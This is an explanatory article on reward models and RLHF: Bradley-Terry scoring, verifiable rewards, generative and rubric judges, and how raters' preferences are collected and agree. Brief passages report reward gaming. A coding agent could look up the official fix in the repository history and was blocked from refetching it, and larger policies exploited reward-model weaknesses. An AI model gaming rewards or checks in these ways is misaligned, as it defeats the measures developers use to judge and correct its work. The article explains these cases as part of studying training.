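# Reward models and RLHF: how a learned score of human preferences differs from the training that uses it

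## What a reward model is and what RLHF does with it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, so that it gives higher numbers to answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. People often confuse the two, probably because most first heard of reward models as part of RLHF. But developers also use reward models for jobs that involve no reinforcement learning, and as of 2026 they do a great deal of reinforcement learning without a reward model.

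Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write the neighbours a short note requesting that they turn their music down after eleven. The request to the chatbot is the *prompt*, and any full answer to it is a *completion*. The language model that writes the answers is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over possible completions, so the same request can yield two different notes. Say one note is three friendly lines and the other fills a page and quotes the tenancy agreement. A *rater*, typically a paid contractor, reads both and picks the friendly one. The prompt, the two notes and the record of that choice make up a *preference pair*.

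The rater made a choice but didn't score the notes. The reward model learns from many such choices to score notes on a scale, where the friendly note might get 1.8 and the long one −0.6. It is useful because it can also score notes no rater has read. It doesn't write notes, and training it doesn't change the policy.

Developers usually build the network out of an existing language model. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. Here, "reward model" without a qualifier means one that learns from preferences. Outcome reward models instead learn from labels that mark a solution as correct or incorrect, and process reward models learn from labels on each step of the reasoning.

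### The three stages of RLHF

Standard RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. After pre-training alone, a language model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers therefore collect prompts with good answers, traditionally written by contractors, and train the model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The fine-tuned model can already write passable responses, such as a note to the neighbours. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference policy*, for use later in RLHF.

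The next stage is fitting the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two or more completions for each prompt, and raters compare them. Developers then fit a network so that the gap between two completions' scores predicts how likely a rater is to choose one over the other, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Here, *reward modelling* means only this stage. It is ordinary supervised learning on labelled data, similar to training a spam filter, and it produces a set of weights that returns scores.

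The scores change the policy only during reinforcement learning. This stage needs prompts, but no example answers or human raters. The policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. They do this because the reward model only estimates human preferences. If friendly openings happen to score well, the policy will drift towards them, even in letters where they are out of place.

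### How the term "reward modeling" narrowed

Older papers use "reward modeling" to mean more than fitting the score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used it for a whole approach to getting an agent to do what its user intends. The approach has two parts, learning a reward function from the user's feedback (the "What?") and training a policy by reinforcement learning to optimise that function (the "How?"). In their design the two parts ran concurrently, with the user giving feedback while the agent trained, much as in the Atari experiments that Christiano and colleagues had published a year earlier. In this older sense, the procedure that people now call RLHF is a case of "reward modeling".

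Current usage is narrower. Lambert gives reward modelling its own chapter and covers policy optimisation in later ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides its subject into collecting preferences, reward modelling and usage. It lists three uses: training a policy, selecting data and ranking a finished model's outputs. The 2018 sense makes the last two awkward to discuss, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow one.

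### Learned rewards and reinforcement learning, together and apart

Whether to learn a reward from people's preferences is one decision and whether to run reinforcement learning is another. That gives four combinations.

| | With reinforcement learning | Without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned reward model** | RLHF | Selecting the best of several completions; filtering data for fine-tuning |
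| **No learned reward model** | Training on verifiable rewards, such as test suites and answer checks | Supervised fine-tuning; direct training on preference pairs |

Large developers rely on the method in the top right-hand cell, though it is easy to overlook. To train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an open model, the chip company NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and sampled several answers to each from another company's model, GLM-5. It then used a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt and added that answer to the data for supervised fine-tuning. People's preferences therefore shaped what the new model imitated before any reinforcement learning began.

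Direct preference optimisation (DPO) belongs in the bottom right-hand cell only in the sense that nobody builds a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, which come from people's comparisons. Zhong and colleagues class it under "implicit reward" because the policy's own probabilities, compared with those of a reference policy, can serve as a score.

### Verifiable rewards

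Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop of RLHF but changes the source of the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as the existing RLHF objective with the reward model replaced by a check that gives a correct answer a positive reward and any other answer zero. The same algorithms can train on these rewards. The survey cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an influential example. One version of it, R1-Zero, learned under this kind of training to spend longer on problems and to revisit its initial approach.

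The check can be simple. In one part of the training for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the policy writes C++ programs for 2,847 problems from past programming olympiads. A machine compiles each program and runs it against the problem's tests, and the reward is 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Other checks give partial credit. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its coding model Mellum 2 partly on tasks where the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. For tasks with simulated calendars and email, a program replays the model's actions and compares the outcome with the correct final state.

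JetBrains also explains most clearly why a developer might do without a reward model. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) say that a program can unambiguously check the response to every prompt in their training set. They therefore didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", meaning one whose errors could outweigh what the policy was supposed to learn. They had around 260,000 prompts for each of two versions of the model, covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge.

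In practice, "verifiable" is used more loosely than that suggests. The same report lists, among the services that compute rewards, a language model that grades free-form answers, which seems to conflict with its claim about every prompt. NVIDIA likewise had a language model check mathematics and science answers when training a reasoning specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super. The Chinese developer StepFun compared using models to verify science and mathematics answers with using a plain answer-matching program for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Over 450 training steps, the models did better by 2.0% on average, presumably because a program can reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form. In all these cases an answer can be right or wrong, and judging that is a different task from predicting which of two notes a rater would rather send, even when a neural network does both.

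A programmatic check doesn't rule out cheating either. When NVIDIA trained a software engineering specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, hidden tests decided the reward, but the agent could find the official fix in the code repository's later history. The developers deleted that history and blocked the commands that could fetch it again from the internet.

### Where laboratories use each kind of reward in 2026

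Technical reports from 2026 show that most reinforcement learning for code, mathematics and agent work now uses rewards from programs that check the answer, while learned reward models are still used where no program can judge whether an answer is good. NVIDIA kept RLHF in its successive models but changed how it was used. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on verifiable rewards was the primary stage, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used RLHF to train a chat specialist. It found that larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, so it trained a larger reward model on more data. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it combined the two kinds of training in one stage, where either a program or the reward model scores each sample, depending on the task.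 It then trained another specialist, mainly by RLHF with newly collected preference data, to improve chat and agreement with human preferences.

Other developers divide the work in a similar way. StepFun uses checkers for tasks with verifiable answers and a learned reward model for the rest. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a hybrid of rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models. It explains that rules are precise but cover only what someone can specify deterministically. A rule can confirm that the note to the neighbours is under a hundred words, but it is much less useful for judging whether the note will cause a conflict.

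Many of these systems use a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning, instead of returning only a number as classic reward models do. This design can use just as much human input as the classic one. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on two collections of human preferences plus synthetic safety data, and StepFun fits its version to preference pairs with a loss similar to the one for classic reward models.

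DeepSeek has gone further and given up conventional reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For everything else, the policy itself acts as the generative reward model, grading answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. DeepSeek trains the policy's grading by reinforcement learning alongside its writing, and says that a minimal set of human annotations is enough. Whether this is still RLHF is partly a matter of taste, since the evaluator is still learned but relies only a little on raters' comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and cautions that developers often document these practices only in part.

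*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) contains the strongest statement in favour of checkable tasks. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm for this model, and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training to the scale, variety and verifiability of its synthetic tasks and environments. The paper describes building tasks for coding agents and for general agents that operate software tools. It is good evidence about where engineering effort now improves models most, but it has little bearing on tone, tact or style.

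### Two meanings of "distilled"

People sometimes say that a reward model distils human preferences. This is close to Lambert's description of reward models as compressing complex features of the data into a representation that later training can use. One network is trained on many separate judgements, from raters who may have disagreed with one another, and learns a single scoring rule.

In machine learning, "distillation" more often means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is classically smaller than the teacher, but the teachers can also be specialists of the student's own size. For DeepSeek-V4, for example, the company trained more than ten specialists and merged them into one model. The student wrote answers, and training shifted its probabilities at each token towards those of the relevant specialist. This merging step uses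 no comparisons from raters or scores from a reward model.

Both kinds of compression can happen in a single product. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA condensed raters' choices into a reward model, used it to train a chat specialist by RLHF, and then distilled that specialist and several others into the final model. The chat specialist handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. A rater's liking for the friendly note can therefore reach the released model directly, as a score during the earlier reinforcement learning, and indirectly, through the word choices of a teacher already trained on such scores.

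## How comparisons become a score

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links raters' choices to a reward model's scores.

### Collecting the comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected its comparisons. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The scale had no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted raters to look closely at small differences. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements on each pair and discarded the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

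The reward model therefore never trained on pairs of responses that raters, as a group, judged about equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models handle such cases. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, with a bigger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

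### Replacing the language model's output

A language model turns the text so far into an internal state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Its final layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with one that has a single output, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds the results. The new layer uses the state at the end of the text because the model processes text from left to right, so only that state can reflect the whole prompt and completion.

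The rest of the network starts from its existing weights, and training adjusts them together with the new layer. This is probably why a few thousand comparisons can be enough. The network can already distinguish a curt note from a friendly one, and mostly has to learn how much raters care about the difference. The starting model also matters. Malik and colleagues found that different fine-tuned versions of the same language model produced reward models with different strengths.

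The network scores one completion at a time. During training, it scores the preferred and rejected completions separately, using the same weights, and the two scores are combined only in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. After training, it can score a single answer on its own, using about as much computation as generating one token.

### The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss

The formula gives the probability that a rater prefers completion A to completion B:

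P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives completion A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, A)) gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The two notes to the neighbours score 1.8 and −0.6, a gap of 2.4, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the friendly one 92% of the time.

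Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r_chosen is the score of the completion the rater picked and r_rejected is the score of the other one. The part after the minus sign is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the rater made. Logarithms turn the product of many probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. If the rater picks the friendly note, the loss is 0.09. If the rater picks the long one, it is 2.49.

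Each training step pushes the chosen completion's score up and the rejected one's down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The strength is 0.08 if the rater picks the friendly note and 0.92 if they pick the long one, so the model learns most from choices it predicted wrongly.

If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. A network can therefore keep widening the gaps on its training pairs without learning anything that applies to new ones. Lambert says that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that further passes can help.

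### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and B to a third answer, C, 60% of the time. Under the formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap between A and B is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the gap between B and C is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap between A and C is their sum, 1.25 (added before rounding). Since σ(1.25) = 0.78, the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

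That prediction is right only if the log odds add up in this way. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states more generally that scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, such as A to B to C and back to A. Raters can easily break this condition. They might judge A against B on tone but A against C on length, and so prefer A to C only 60% of the time.

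Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all of these rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit predicts 63% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 67% for A over C. Each prediction is wrong by almost seven percentage points, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't reduce these errors.

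Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect careful judgement either. As *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, a consistent habit of preferring familiar formats or concise answers fits the formula perfectly, so it becomes part of the score.

The percentages must also come from the same mix of raters, and they are only estimates. With 100 comparisons, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points. Real preference data usually has only a few judgements per pair, so the network must estimate probabilities from how raters chose between similar answers. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and it often works well.

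### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Add the same constant c to both scores in a pair, and the prediction doesn't change:

σ((r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Adding a constant c to the scores of both completions in a preference pair doesn't change the loss. Scores of 1.8 and −0.6, for example, give the same loss as 101.8 and 99.4. Both completions answer the same prompt, so c can differ from one prompt to the next, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out. In practice one network scores every prompt, so the constants aren't completely arbitrary, but the comparisons don't determine them. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax calculation therefore doesn't mean the poem is the better answer.

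As a result, raw scores can look odd. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on a standard benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that such scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other answers to the same prompt. Developers can use them to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but can't safely use them to delete every answer in a data set that scores below zero. Shifting all scores so that some reference answers average zero doesn't solve this, because the constant that needs correcting can differ for each prompt. Some reinforcement learning algorithms avoid the problem by subtracting the average score of the answers sampled for the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

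The comparisons constrain the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 70% chance that raters choose response A over response B into 84%, which would increase the loss if raters chose A 70% of the time.

Even within one prompt, the comparisons have to link the answers for their scores to be comparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that when the same fixed set of items appears in many comparisons, the classical theory can recover their scores up to a constant, provided that chains of comparisons link all of them. In RLHF almost every completion is unique, so the links have to depend on features that completions share. If raters have never compared anything like a sonnet with anything like a limerick, the difference between a sonnet's score and a limerick's means little.

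### Margins, ratings and rankings

A preference pair normally records only which answer won, even if the rater also said by how much. For Llama 2, Meta used the extra information by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If a rater gives one answer 5 out of 5 and another 2, the margin might be 3. The reward model must then score the first answer 3 points higher than the second to get the same loss that equal scores would give without the margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

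Another option is to predict ratings directly. NVIDIA's raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the researchers trained a network to predict that number by minimising the squared error. These scores have a common scale, so a developer can keep every answer that scores above 3, whatever the prompt. But raters may not agree on what a 3 means, and ratings miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

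*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares these methods by training the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts and answers. It tests each resulting model on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and counts how often the model scores the better answer higher. The plain Bradley-Terry loss and the margin version both reached 91.5%. Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference gave 92.7%, and predicting helpfulness ratings gave 93.0%. Training on ratings and then on comparisons reached 93.7%, which suggests that the two kinds of data contain partly different information.

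Raters can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. Shuffling these pairs into the training data made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI trained on all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

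The Plackett-Luce model treats a whole ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. With the scores from the worked example, A comes first with probability 58% and B then beats C with probability 60%, so the full order A, B, C has a probability of 35%. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

A reward model can also predict a probability distribution over an answer's quality instead of a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes this approach and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of it under certain assumptions.

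### Outcome and process reward models

Outcome reward models learn from single solutions marked right or wrong, so they don't need pairs. In the version Lambert treats as standard, the network gives a probability of success at every token. Training pushes all of these probabilities towards 1 if the final answer is correct and towards 0 if it isn't. In principle, an output of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, whatever the prompt.

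Suppose a solution contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. An outcome reward model learns from a label of "correct" on every token, including those in the errors. A process reward model learns from a label at the end of each step, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", so its training data would mark both errors. The drawback is that a person or program has to label every step.

Some researchers train a reward model on preference pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and call it an outcome reward model. Lambert argues that it is still a Bradley-Terry model, since it learns from the gap between two scores.

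### Generative reward models

A preference label records which answer won, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry model therefore can't identify which qualities decided a choice, and tends to learn surface features that happen to correlate with winning. Generative reward models might do better because they can work through the reasons before choosing an answer.

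In the usual design, a language model keeps its word-predicting output. It takes judging instructions, the prompt and both answers as input, and produces the letter A or B. *GRAM* (2025) describes training such a model like any other language model, by making the correct letter more probable. Newer versions write out their reasoning before the verdict and learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the rater's choice. According to *R-Align* (2026), this training usually checks only the verdict. A model can get full reward for a correct verdict with bad reasons, so a persuasive explanation isn't strong evidence that the judgement is sound.

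Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, not a letter. One solution is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability of the winning letter as the score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs. One model writes the reasoning, and a copy with a single-number output reads that reasoning and scores the answers.

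### Rubric-based scores

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula for turning a rubric into a score. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. Each criterion has a weight, positive if it is desirable and negative if it is undesirable. The answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, and the score is the share of the total weight earned.

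A rubric for the note to the neighbours might give a weight of 3 to naming the time, 2 to sounding friendly and −2 to making threats. The friendly note names the time and makes no threats, so it scores 1. The long note names the time but isn't friendly. If the judge counts quoting the tenancy agreement as a threat, the long note scores 3/7, or 0.43.

These scores always lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't necessarily comparable across prompts, because a 0.8 on an easy rubric may reflect a worse answer than a 0.6 on a demanding one. They also depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Models can write the criteria too. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes them for each prompt and another checks the answer against them. Rubrics can also supplement answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes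 rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from people's written comments on answers. The researchers used a language model to extract judgements such as "code readability: no", and kept a criterion only if all of an answer's raters had commented on it in similar terms. This cut about 1.2 million judgements to 33,000. They then trained a model to output "yes" or "no" for whether an answer meets a given criterion. The score is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Users can choose the criterion when they run the model.

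### How scalar and generative models compare

Early results favoured scalar models, which output a single number. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write out raters' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5%. A version trained only on the verdict scored 90.0%. But the training set had only about 6,600 tasks, and the first model learned to imitate written reasons, with no reward for reasoning its way to the right verdict.

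Results on RewardBench 2, published in mid-2025, were more mixed. For most of the benchmark's prompts, a model must pick the one right answer out of four. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest at 84.1%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini did better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% against 98.4%).

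*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of written reasoning. It trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge either immediately, with its first token, or after reasoning. The table shows its results alongside those from *RLBFF*, whose models learned from similar data but had different starting points. RM-Bench tests whether models detect subtle differences in content despite distracting differences in style, and JudgeBench tests objective judgements on difficult tasks.

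| Model | Source | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict, 8B | Wu and colleagues | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Verdict after reasoning, 8B | Wu and colleagues | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8B | Wu and colleagues | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, 70B | Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF* | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative, trained on preferences, 49B | Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF* | 82.7 | 75.1 |
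| Scalar, yes/no criteria, 70B | Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF* | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Generative, yes/no criteria, 32B | Wang and colleagues, *RLBFF* | 86.2 | 81.4 |

Reasoning before the verdict raised the same model's scores by seven to eight points on both benchmarks. An immediate verdict isn't quite a classic scalar score, since the model sees both answers at once, but the *RLBFF* results support the same conclusion. Together, these results suggest that, for tasks with objectively right answers, Lambert's textbook is out of date in saying that generative models tend to trail existing reward models in evaluations. However, Skywork-Reward-V2 beat the reasoning model on JudgeBench without writing out any reasoning. It was trained on about 20 million annotations, against 20,000 examples for Wu and colleagues' model, so a lot of data can apparently make up for much of the missing reasoning.

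Generative models did worse on qualities other than correctness. *RLBFF* includes a benchmark of 487 human-labelled cases covering qualities such as clarity, relevance and repetition. The best generative model scored 83.8%, compared with 89.5% for the Bradley-Terry model and 91.6% for the scalar model with yes/no criteria. The researchers suggest this is because generative models usually start out as reasoning models, whose earlier training mostly rewarded correctness.

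Generative models can also be sensitive to the order of the answers. One that *RLBFF* tested on JudgeBench picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when it came first, but 65.1% when it came second. A model that scores each answer separately can't have this problem.

Generative reward models are also slower than scalar ones. In *RLBFF*, the scalar models took under a tenth of a second per task and the generative ones more than ten seconds, a difference that adds up over the millions of answers a training run may need to score. Wu and colleagues had their model reason only when its immediate verdict was uncertain, which used 22.5% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. For narrow uses, the model can be far smaller. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained a 400-million-parameter reasoning specialist that scored 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, against 90.6% for a model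 175 times its size, though the small model had the advantage of seeing both answers together.

A model that judges answers more accurately doesn't always provide a better reward for training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model. The generative model ranked answers much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when its scores guided reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to how the verdict is converted into a number. After a page of reasoning, the model is often almost certain of the letter it gives as its verdict, so a slightly better answer and a far better one both score close to 1.

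Their solution is to have the generative model compare the sampled answers and reward each answer according to how many comparisons it wins. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, this raised the trained policy's result from 35.8% to 41.3%. The generative model sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which a scalar model can't do because its scores always put answers in a consistent order. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to repeat the comparisons and override the results with the least support.

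## Whose preferences the score represents

A reward model learns to predict the choices of particular people who followed particular instructions. Developers publish little about the people or the instructions. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, nobody has, as of 2026, released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. InstructGPT and NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets are among the best-documented cases.

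### The raters and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their models' values and data, 53% of the contractors were South-East Asian and 17% American, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no such information for GPT-4.

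OpenAI chose its raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, say that because of this guidance, the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they supplied most of the prompts. For much of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

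The instructions raters receive can change what the score rewards. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the result. OpenAI also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer.

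NVIDIA used far more raters, about 1,000 for *HelpSteer2* (2024) and more than 6,400, from 77 countries and regions, for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but couldn't use language models.

Even the company supplying the raters may matter. Scale AI's raters usually called one answer "better". Raters from a second company, Translated, judged answers in languages other than English and more often called one only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less.

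For the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA had a language model classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. About 90% of the reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that raters focus on substance. They may be right, but people don't always know what swayed them, and raters told to judge substance have a reason to cite it.

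Voters on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, are a very different group. Visitors type their own prompts, compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on each of several dozen public data sets. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4% accuracy against 65.5% for the one trained on HelpSteer3. But on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle differences in content, the Arena model scored only 58.4% and the HelpSteer3 model scored 70.4%. The data sets differed in their prompts as well as their people, but the results show that a score that predicts one group's votes well can be a poor guide to subtle differences in content.

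### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A second, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed on 77%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, reports 72% agreement. Agreement was lower still in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where raters picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time for summaries and 38% for the sentiment of a passage, where chance would give 25%.

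Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same agreement rate. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 73% of the time if raters split 84 to 16 on every comparison. The rate would be the same if raters were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. In the first case, the 16% could be the same people every time, with consistently different tastes, or different people making occasional mistakes.

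Some of the disagreement is certainly error. On the summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can correct an oversight, although it can also lead people to defer to whoever argues best. Using the majority choice of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%.

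Clearer guidelines have a similar effect. At the start of *HelpSteer2*, raters' agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified points such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. The raters agreed more partly because they adopted NVIDIA's answers to questions on which they had differed.

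*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.89, but only after the researchers had filtered out disagreements, as they did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raters agreed less often before the filtering. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison for InstructGPT, so disagreement can't be measured for most of that data.

### Labels from AI models

Language models now do much of the rating of answers. GPT-4 replaced human raters for UltraFeedback, a widely used data set from 2023. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86.0% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark and tends to favour its own answers. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, despite having the strongest models. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

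Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from Skywork AI, shows how small the human share of preference labeling can be. The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, worked on the data.

In the first stage, language models described each pair, including how objective and how controversial the choice was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. The annotators used these guidelines to judge some of the pairs, and checked facts and code with search engines and chatbots. The developers then trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong and had several language models label similar ones, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered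 and relabelled the remaining tens of millions without human involvement.

Liu and colleagues say humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may be much lower, since they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 100,000. Even 500,000 would be under 2% of the training data.

That small share made a large difference. In a test on one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Another test varied what the annotators could use. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had the AI-written descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and chatbots as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from people checking answers carefully,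 and little from their unaided preferences, which makes sense for benchmarks that mostly test whether an answer is correct.

The researchers also had different combinations of people and models relabel the human-verified pairs and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Method of labelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
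| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

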